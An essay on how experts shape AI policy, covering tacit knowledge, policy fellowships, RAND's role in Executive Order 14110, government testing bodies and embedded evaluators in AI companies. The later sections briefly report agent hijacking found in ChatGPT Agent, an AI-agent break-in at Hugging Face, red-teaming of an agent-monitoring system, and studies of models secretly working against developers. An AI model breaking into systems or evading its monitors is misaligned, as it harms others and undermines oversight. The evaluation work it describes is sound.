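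Interactional expertise can take a person a long way into a technical dispute. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, who directed the American project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins contended that the team's work on a prototype with 40-metre arms had not yet taught them enough about noise to build machines costing $100 million with confidence. Barish answered that the remaining work was engineering. Officials face a similar question when a developer presents tests on a small system as evidence about a much larger one. Collins had taken his case from a disaffected scientist on the project, but he understood it well enough to press it on the director.

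Collins and Evans also worry that people will use their term loosely. They don't think someone who has attended a few briefings can use it to justify taking part in technical debates, and they want people to establish the grounds of their expertise separately.

### What officials know and experts do not

Experts can be equally unfamiliar with how government works. Policy know-how is the tacit knowledge that officials and their staff have of who must agree to a decision, in what order, and with what wording. A researcher may recommend that the state test frontier models before release without knowing which department has the legal power to do it, which minister would lose authority, or that calling the scheme a "licence" would drive away half its supporters.

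Jo Maybin observed officials using this knowledge in England's Department of Health in 2010 and 2011. *Knowledge and Knowing in Policy Work* (Maybin, 2013) draws on 60 hours of interviews and meetings, mostly with mid-ranking civil servants. They had no written rules for getting a policy through, but they behaved as though four applied. An official had to secure a powerful patron, link the proposal to a rising agenda, build a consensus around it, and prepare its defence against criticism in advance. Each of these took judgement. For instance, officials had to sense who was most powerful, which was not always the most senior person.

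Officials learned this by doing it, by watching others, and from colleagues' stories. One had developed a strategy without involving the department's senior figures and blamed its failure on that, so the next time she brought the directors in. Maybin heard of policies that failed because they lacked a strong enough patron or clashed with a dominant agenda, but of none that officials shelved because outside groups would not agree. An expert who has persuaded every professor in her field but nobody influential in the department may therefore have little effect on policy. However, Maybin studied only one health department, and governments may find AI companies harder to overrule than the groups those officials dealt with.

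After working out the rules, Maybin asked herself whether she could take over one of these jobs the next day and do it just as well. She thought she would make a good apprentice at best.

Alex Stevens, a criminologist, spent six months of 2009 as a policy adviser in a British government team that worked on crime and social policy. In *Telling policy stories*, Stevens (2011) found that his colleagues believed in evidence but had too much of it. He counted 15 kinds of evidence in their discussions, including the television drama *The Wire*. Any proposal needed the agreement of senior civil servants, special advisers and ministers in every department with an interest, so his colleagues worked hard on a story that would persuade all of them.

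One of Stevens's own drafts shows how caveats get lost. He wrote a short section on the cost of a social problem and included caveats because the academic estimates were very uncertain. His colleagues took the caveats out, and he tried to put some back each time the document returned to him. When an analyst in another department objected to the figures, a colleague whom Stevens calls Phillip replied that they were reliable because an academic had produced them. Stevens said he would never have published them in that form. "We don't want to overclaim, but we need to sell the policy," Phillip told him. The final document used a headline figure from an earlier government report, with no supporting evidence, and put some of the caveats in an annex.

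Stevens could fight for his caveats because the drafts kept coming back to him. An outside author of a report on AI would not have known that anyone had removed the caveats. That is one argument for placing experts inside institutions, for example through fellowships and secondments.

Ambitious civil servants had reasons to prefer know-how to subject knowledge. Colleagues told Stevens that getting ahead meant not specialising, being useful, and finding supporters higher up. A typical view on one department's web chat was that nobody should stay in a post for more than three years. Collins needed far longer than three years to become fluent in physics. If a government moves its officials on this quickly, it will keep losing whatever feel for AI they acquire.

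How officials learn about a subject also helps to explain the weak record of written evidence. Maybin reports in *Experience-based policymaking* that officials used large studies and cost-benefit analyses mainly to persuade colleagues and to defend decisions already made. To understand an issue, they preferred to see it firsthand or talk to someone who could give them a quick, opinionated summary. Conversation brings out relational tacit knowledge because the listener can ask questions that a report's author did not foresee.

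### Dafoe's argument about where the value lies

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, based a theory of research funding on a similar idea. In *AI Governance* (2020), he argues that research on governing AI can do good in two stages. It first produces assets, which later help people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state make important decisions well. An asset can be a technical solution or a strategic insight, but it can also be a shared perception of a risk, or a competent adviser with credibility and connections.

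People who hold what Dafoe calls the product model value research for its written answers to specific questions. The model suits well-defined problems, such as making a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the finished product should do. Dafoe says researchers help sustain the model because they win grants by telling a concrete story about results.

Dafoe prefers what he calls the field-building model, which also counts the benefits of research beyond the written product. Specialists from other disciplines turn their attention to AI, researchers become more competent, and thoughtful people gain authority and prestige. The network grows, and institutes train junior researchers, find out who is good, and place them in jobs. He estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research lies in these benefits. For technical AI safety research, he thinks the written product accounts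 for a larger share of the value, though still less than half.

Dafoe thinks competition to develop advanced AI may one day require international control, but nobody can foresee the technology, the rival governments or the people in charge. He considers any blueprint written many years ahead "almost guaranteed to fail". The people who tried to write it will still have learned how the problem works, and they can adapt that understanding when the time comes. He has learned things this way that he could not easily write down but could apply to a particular situation.

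Dafoe thinks it may still be best for most researchers to concentrate on good research products, much as governments award grants on the merits of the research and get trained people as a by-product. He also concedes that the product model is stronger when a problem is urgent and somebody must draft a text, such as the constitution of a new institution. Others put more weight on proposals drafted beforehand, which they think get adopted in a crisis because they are ready.

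### The atomic energy consultants of 1946

Dafoe's historical case is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. The novelist H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and he helped physicists such as Leo Szilard to see early that the world would need global control of them. None of this gave the American government a plan. In January 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the United Nations. The committee decided it needed help.

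In a letter reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, the committee said it looked for men "of recognized attainments and varied background" who would give the work most of their time. It appointed five on 23 January. David Lilienthal, the chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency, and Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company. Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto was a plutonium chemist, and Harry Winne of General Electric had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. So the beginners were Lilienthal, Barnard and the politicians they reported to.

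Acheson recalled in his memoirs that Oppenheimer lectured him and another committee member after dinner, drawing neutrons and electrons as little figures on a borrowed blackboard, until he gave up and said that his pupils seemed to believe the particles really were little men. The consultants studied the subject more thoroughly. In their introduction, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they describe giving the problem virtually all their time for more than seven weeks. They visited the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and spent days consulting scientists, industrial experts and geologists. From 25 February they met almost continuously to write, and they finished on 16 March.

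Lilienthal and Barnard had quickly acquired something like interactional expertise. The board used what it knew to reject the obvious plan, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. It judged that inspection and policing alone were unlikely to work. Oppenheimer contributed the idea of controlling weapons from the uranium mines onward, according to Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*. The board proposed an international authority that would itself control the mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to individual countries. To divide the work this way, the board's members had to understand which steps in making a bomb were hard to hide and which a power industry would need anyway.

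In Dafoe's account, General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, almost scuttled the report. He also helped convince American leaders that their country would keep its monopoly on the bomb for a long time. They could do little to check this, because Groves controlled the information about the weapons and about the world's uranium. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The report then passed to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States in the UN negotiations. Dafoe says that Baruch distorted the plan and advocated it poorly, whereas a lecture in Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) describes his proposal as following the report's recommendations. Both descriptions have some merit, since Baruch kept the international authority but insisted on punishment for violators that no great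 power could veto. The Soviet Union valued its veto highly. According to the Nuclear Museum, which draws on the historian Steven Neuse, the Soviet Union did not accept Baruch's terms, the United States refused to compromise, and the talks stalled.

The episode supports part of Dafoe's argument well. Five people with the right knowledge, or with time to absorb it from others, produced in weeks what nobody could have written years earlier. It is weaker evidence that most of the value lay in unwritten knowledge, since what the consultants knew reached Baruch largely through a written report. Baruch seems to have changed the plan because he wanted enforcement, not because he misunderstood it, and an evening with Oppenheimer at the blackboard might not have changed his mind. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and he may well have refused any American plan.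 The consultants lacked control of the negotiation, and Dafoe himself concludes that competent experts also need trusted access to decision-makers.

### Testing the argument

Dafoe's 80% is a guess. He gives no method for it, and it's hard to think of one because the assets aren't separate. A researcher becomes competent by writing the paper, so without the paper some of the competence would be lost too. He also led an institute that trained the kind of people whose value he was estimating. But he presents the figure as his own estimate, and a funder who pays only for reports is also assuming, without measurement, that everything else is worth close to nothing. Maybin's observations of how officials learn suggest that Dafoe is right about the direction.

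The Brazilian mayors whom Hjort and colleagues studied received an instructor, a template letter and a printed summary together, so nobody knows how much the instructor added. It would not be hard to run a trial that gives some officials a report and others the same report and an hour with its author. That would test only one of Dafoe's assets, and it could not measure the slow growth of a field.

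Outsiders cannot check unwritten knowledge, and Dafoe's own case shows the danger. American leaders believed Groves about the monopoly partly because so few other people had seen the figures. Phillip asked another department for similar trust when he vouched for Stevens's estimates by mentioning his profession. The best reply is that written advice is harder to check than it looks, since Weber's paper would have fooled an official who had only the text. Much of what experts leave out could also be written down, so a decision-maker can ask them to record how long the testers tried, which results they dropped and who disagreed. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a critic can find an error in a published report five years later, while an error made in conversation usually leaves no record.

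Valuing experts' unwritten knowledge also favours people who are already close to power. Maybin (2016), in *How proximity and trust are key factors in getting research to feed*, found that research was most likely to have an effect through personal contact between researchers and policymakers, which can narrow the range of knowledge policymakers use and causes trouble when someone changes jobs. Stevens watched useful friendships form in pubs and at football games, mostly among men. The problem is worse for AI, because employees of the leading companies have the most experience with the strongest models, so a government seeking tacit knowledge will find much of it in the firms it may want to regulate.

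Interactional expertise is a partial answer, because people can acquire it without working for a developer. Regulators, academics and campaigners could learn to question a company's engineers. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, also separate expertise from political rights, so knowing more about a technology does not by itself entitle anyone to a larger say in what society does with it. Maybin wants officials to hold their informal briefings with a wider range of people. But Collins learned his physics because physicists let him into their meetings for years, and an AI company has no obligation to let its critics into its own.

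## How experts are placed inside governments and companies

An expert who works alongside the people writing a rule can tell them what her reports leave out, and she may still be there when someone deletes a caveat. Institutions bring in these embedded experts in several ways, which differ in who chooses and pays the expert and in whether she sees drafts before they are final.

| Route | Who selects the expert | Who pays | Daily work | When she can change a text |
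|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship in a legislature or agency | The programme picks the fellow, and an office agrees to take her | Usually foundations and other donors | Briefing members, reading proposals, drafting under senior staff | At any stage, as long as her office has the bill |
| Think-tank staff who help officials draft | Officials, often people they already know | The think tank, from grants and contracts | Suggesting wording and answering questions | Early, before most other interests have seen a draft |
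| Government testing body | The government | Taxpayers | Testing models and advising officials | Before a model's release, or while departments write standards |
| Resident assessors in a company | The company | Terms vary, and some assessors take no fee | Examining models, training records and safeguards | Rarely, because they write their own reports and not the company's policy |

### Fellowships

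Few AI specialists work for the US government. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity profile for donors. The government hires slowly and pays scientists much less than companies do. Fellowship programmes avoid both obstacles by recruiting specialists, teaching them how Washington works and paying them to serve as extra staff in government offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a congressional fellowship since 1973, and TechCongress has placed engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices since 2016.

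The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which specialises in AI and biosecurity, has caused more argument than either. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced its money to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance the grant-maker, which set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first group of fellows. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits cover fellows' salaries.

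By then Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI and worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for AI developers. Others had posts at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees that handle AI.

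A fellow's work depends on the office. Open Philanthropy told applicants they would help draft legislation and explain technology to members of Congress. Politico found photographs showing at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, did little on AI policy, and an aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research funding. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. So a fellow can follow a bill from the first outline to the vote and object to changes in its definitions, but the office can overrule her.

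Founders Pledge credits Horizon with placing more than 50 fellows. It reports that Horizon found a post for every fellow it selected, and that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge had interviewed fellows and was recommending Horizon to donors. It thought it was too early to judge how the fellowship affects careers. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so some would have stayed without it. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be a better test.

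Even an excellent result on that test would show only that experts are present. A fellow with a desk in the Senate can be heard, but being heard is the lowest level of adoption. Nobody has published a study of whether offices with AI fellows write different bills from similar offices without them. This would be hard to study well, because an office that asks for an AI fellow probably cared about AI already.

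### RAND and Executive Order 14110

Officials can also ask outside specialists to suggest wording without hiring them. The best-known AI case is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models to report on their training to the government and share the results of safety tests. Staff at RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, contributed to that section, though accounts differ about how much.

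Some of them had worked in the White House. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had overseen policy on technology and national security there earlier in Biden's term, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked alongside him. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told them it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he asked this because the plan was unfinished. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI in September, six weeks before the order.

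Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, compared the two accounts in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, and that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its role and name everyone who had worked on the order.

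The two accounts of RAND's part are compatible, since an initial recommendation can arrive as a page of draft text. The match Cruz drew between the testimony and the order is suggestive, but Alstott testified so late that RAND may already have been advising the White House, and he may have told senators the same things. The match also doesn't show what the White House would have done without RAND. It had already obtained voluntary promises on safety testing from leading developers that July, so it was moving in this direction before most of the drafting. Cruz was also a hostile source. He presented Section 4 as a plan to control speech and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

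If Politico's account is roughly right, this is one of the fastest known cases of an AI expert's draft becoming a binding government instruction. During the same months, Congress considered a licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley but never passed it. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so officials who want outside wording can use it within weeks.

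A new president can revoke an executive order with one signature. In April 2024 Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra of RAND warned that this could happen to Biden's order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. The Commerce Department did not propose a rule for regular reporting until autumn 2024, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, commented on it that October. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the department never finished the rule. RAND's involvement probably didn't cause the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, two months before Cruz wrote his letter. But the story of RAND's involvement gave the order's opponents a reason to call it the work of a private network.

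In China, outside scholars take part in drafting more routinely. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes a funnel in which university scholars, state-linked research institutes and company researchers debate a problem before the internet regulator and other agencies choose what to put in a rule. Some of the scholars also advise the agencies as they draft, and can affect the details. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules for generative AI that made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After criticism from academics and companies, the final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. However, the Communist Party's leaders set the aims, and agencies seldom disclose who proposed a clause, so outsiders would find it harder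 to trace the influence of a Chinese equivalent of RAND.

### Testing bodies inside government

Governments can also hire experts. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test frontier models by agreement with the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions joint work on safeguards against biological misuse. The people who run the tests are civil servants, so they can explain the results to ministers before a paper is published.

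Some of the institute's staff have moved even closer to decision-makers. In 2025 the prime minister made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his adviser on AI. Leung had earlier worked on governance at OpenAI, so even a government that pays for its own experts may hire them from the companies it wants to understand. Outsiders can't easily tell how such advice affects decisions, because British civil servants normally advise ministers in confidence.

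CAISI, the American counterpart, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In its best work, from 2025, its in-house testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that such collaborations had led to real security improvements, though it had reason to describe the partnership warmly. A report of a specific flaw is also among the easiest kinds of advice to adopt, since a company can fix the flaw without asking anyone outside.

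### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he was removed after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. But a Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

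NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. None of these accounts gives his time at OpenAI as a reason for his removal. If the reports are right, the White House was probably reacting to its dispute with one company rather than applying a general rule against people from the industry.

Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over. He resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director. The vacancy came soon after the June 2026 executive order on AI, which asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review (Stanciuc, *Head of America's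 AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

In July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV reported that the participants included the Commerce and Homeland Security departments but not CAISI. CAISI may still have helped through the Commerce Department. But its team had shown with ChatGPT Agent that it could find vulnerabilities, so its absence suggests that the organisers either did not think of it or did not want it.

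The centre's chain of command had also become less clear. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to a news report that CNA relayed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff's newer reporting line to the White House is informal. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

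Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that access to the president's circle might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but findings reported informally are hard for others to check, and by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants a law that would make the centre a permanent part of NIST. A law would be harder to undo than an executive order, but it would not stop a president from frequently replacing the director.

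### Resident assessors in AI companies

Companies began to offer outside experts places in their offices in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the break-in for the public had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access".

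Later that month, the leading companies signed voluntary White House commitments on outside audits. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had started work. Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. Earlier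 that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over publication.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which the regulator's examiners work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end the agreement.

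Clubic also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on risk. These conversations are an embedded expert's main advantage over someone who reads a report, because employees can tell her which results worried them. But METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even when they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but also leaves most of what METR learns this way with six people.

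Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from statements by OpenAI and the assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz collects several of these statements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

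| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
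| Transluce, for six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its own report, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, decides on requests for more access, and supplies computing power and equipment but pays no fee. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings will not be public, but they will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

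Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, accused OpenAI of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

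OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools. The parent organisation of Mother Jones, one of the harshest critics, is suing OpenAI, and Korbak had his own grievance. But Transluce's published terms and the wording that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo show that neither organisation has anything close to an employee's access, which supports the critics' central point.

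Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this much voluntarily, but noted that none of the four assessments would check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. A board or legislator would probably want that question answered before most of the others.

Shorter visits had already produced useful advice. METR reports that in a three-week exercise, one of its researchers and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such findings give a company specific problems to fix. Nobody yet knows whether a resident assessor can persuade a company to delay a model, because the agreements are only weeks old and OpenAI's pilots are due to end in a few months.

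### Disputes over who chooses the advisers

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that appeared independent.

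Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not direct fellows to particular offices and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that complicates both answers. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

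He did say that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships would become unnecessary. This is a fair defence of fellowships as a stopgap, but it does not answer Skaggs, because an office can easily disclose who pays a fellow even if the arrangement is temporary.

Other critics object more to the ideas that come with the money than to the money itself. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would crowd out work on harms that AI already causes, such as bias. He thought Congress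 would focus on AI only once before losing interest. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

The disagreement is about whether attention to one kind of risk takes attention away from another. Executive Order 14110 is some evidence for Hiday's view, because it also covers civil rights, privacy and workers. But a president has thousands of staff to work on different sections, while a senator may have one person for all of technology. Even if Horizon does not screen applicants for their opinions, its fellows could still be disproportionately worried about extinction if people with that worry are much more likely to apply. Nobody has published a count of what AI fellows believe.

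The charge of capture concerns the AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. While running RAND, Matheny joined a trust that oversees Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licences for advanced AI would suit companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because few others could afford to comply, but Levine said that rules for frontier models burden the richest developers and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Hiday said that Matheny had no financial interest as a trustee.

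Raji and Levine may each be right about different firms. A rule that applies only above a high threshold costs a small company nothing today, but it makes growing into a rival more expensive later. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because he thought it looked like picking winners. If the network was working for Anthropic's commercial benefit, it was recommending a policy that one of the company's founders publicly opposed.

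The argument has continued since Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used official records to report that Matheny had used a little-known law to hire White House staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some critics in the article call this a conflict of interest. But Matheny served there from March 2021 to June 2022, when Anthropic was a new company, and he and its founders were already part of a circle worried about advanced AI. Shared beliefs would lead to much the same policies as a favour to the company, and hiring records can't show which was the cause.

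Decision-makers may reasonably discount advisers with a stake in the outcome, but a ban on everyone with ties to a leading developer would shrink an already small supply of advisers. It would have excluded Burns from CAISI and Leung from Downing Street. Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods are less restrictive remedies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) includes rules on both for its assessors, and a legislature could ask the same of its fellows.

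## What makes an adviser believed

A decision-maker can learn from disclosure rules who pays her advisers, but she still has to decide how far to believe them. According to Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, people who cannot check a claim themselves judge its credibility "by proxy". They consider how the experts reached their conclusion, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before.

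### Competence, independence, agreement and record

Those proxies stand in for four separate things, and an adviser can have some without the others. One is competence, meaning knowledge of the subject. Outsiders judge it poorly, so they rely on prizes, job titles and well-known employers. Collins found that social scientists gave physicists and non-physicists about the same marks. A prize for inventing a way to train AI systems is good evidence that its winner understands them, but much weaker evidence that he knows which law would make them safer.

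An adviser is independent if they neither gain nor lose from what the decision-maker concludes. People usually ask about money, but a campaigner who has given ten years to a cause also has something at stake. On AI, the most competent advisers are often not independent, because company staff know the strongest models best. If the press reports about Collin Burns's removal from CAISI are right, the White House gave more weight to his past employer than to his knowledge.

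*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models the conflict between loyalty and expertise mathematically. A leader can consult an adviser who shares her politics but knows less, a better-informed one who is more biased, or both. If she starts with both and the informed adviser becomes more biased, it may be best to drop the loyal one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. She should replace the informed adviser only if the bias grows further. Real leaders may not behave like this, but the model shows that bias alone is a poor reason to stop listening to someone.

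Agreement among experts matters because a decision-maker who hears opposite opinions has to choose which expert to believe. Cash and colleagues note that opponents of an assessment play up any disagreement to discredit it. Even one dissenting professor can therefore be very useful to an industry that wants no rules.

An adviser's record is the easiest of the four to check, if events have tested it. Farmers soon find out whether a drought forecast was right. AI specialists have records of predicting things such as how fast test scores would rise, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

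People are also more likely to believe a source that others already believe, according to Cash and colleagues. Credibility can build quickly this way and collapse just as fast, as Joseph Weber's did among physicists.

### Relevance and fairness

Credible advice often goes unused. Cash and colleagues studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They found that users also wanted information to be salient, meaning relevant to a choice they faced and available in time for it, and legitimate, meaning that its producers had treated the different people affected fairly. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) repeats the argument. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, that work drew on more than 30 case studies.

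Cash and colleagues think each quality has a threshold, so plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. The governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they weren't asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

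Raising one quality can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but critics can say politics has tainted the science. Scientists who keep officials away avoid that charge but risk producing an irrelevant report.

The evidence for this comes from case studies in which the researchers already knew whether people had used the information. With hindsight, it is easy to find something an ignored report lacked. The three qualities are probably more useful to an adviser as a checklist than as a way to predict which advice will succeed.

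Relevance also varies from listener to listener. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes an event where an Oxford University team briefed British parliamentarians on how the country could secure access to frontier models. The team had prepared for months and had a script of under five minutes, but few conversations followed it. Some visitors asked about national security, others about economic growth, infrastructure or skills. Wymes thought the relationships that began that day were probably worth more than any single briefing, but reports no decision that changed.

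How an adviser presents her role also affects how far people believe her. Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, distinguishes four roles for an expert. The pure scientist stays out of policy. The science arbiter answers factual questions, usually on a committee. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, while the honest broker tries to clarify or widen it. *Making sense of science in policy and politics* compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should.

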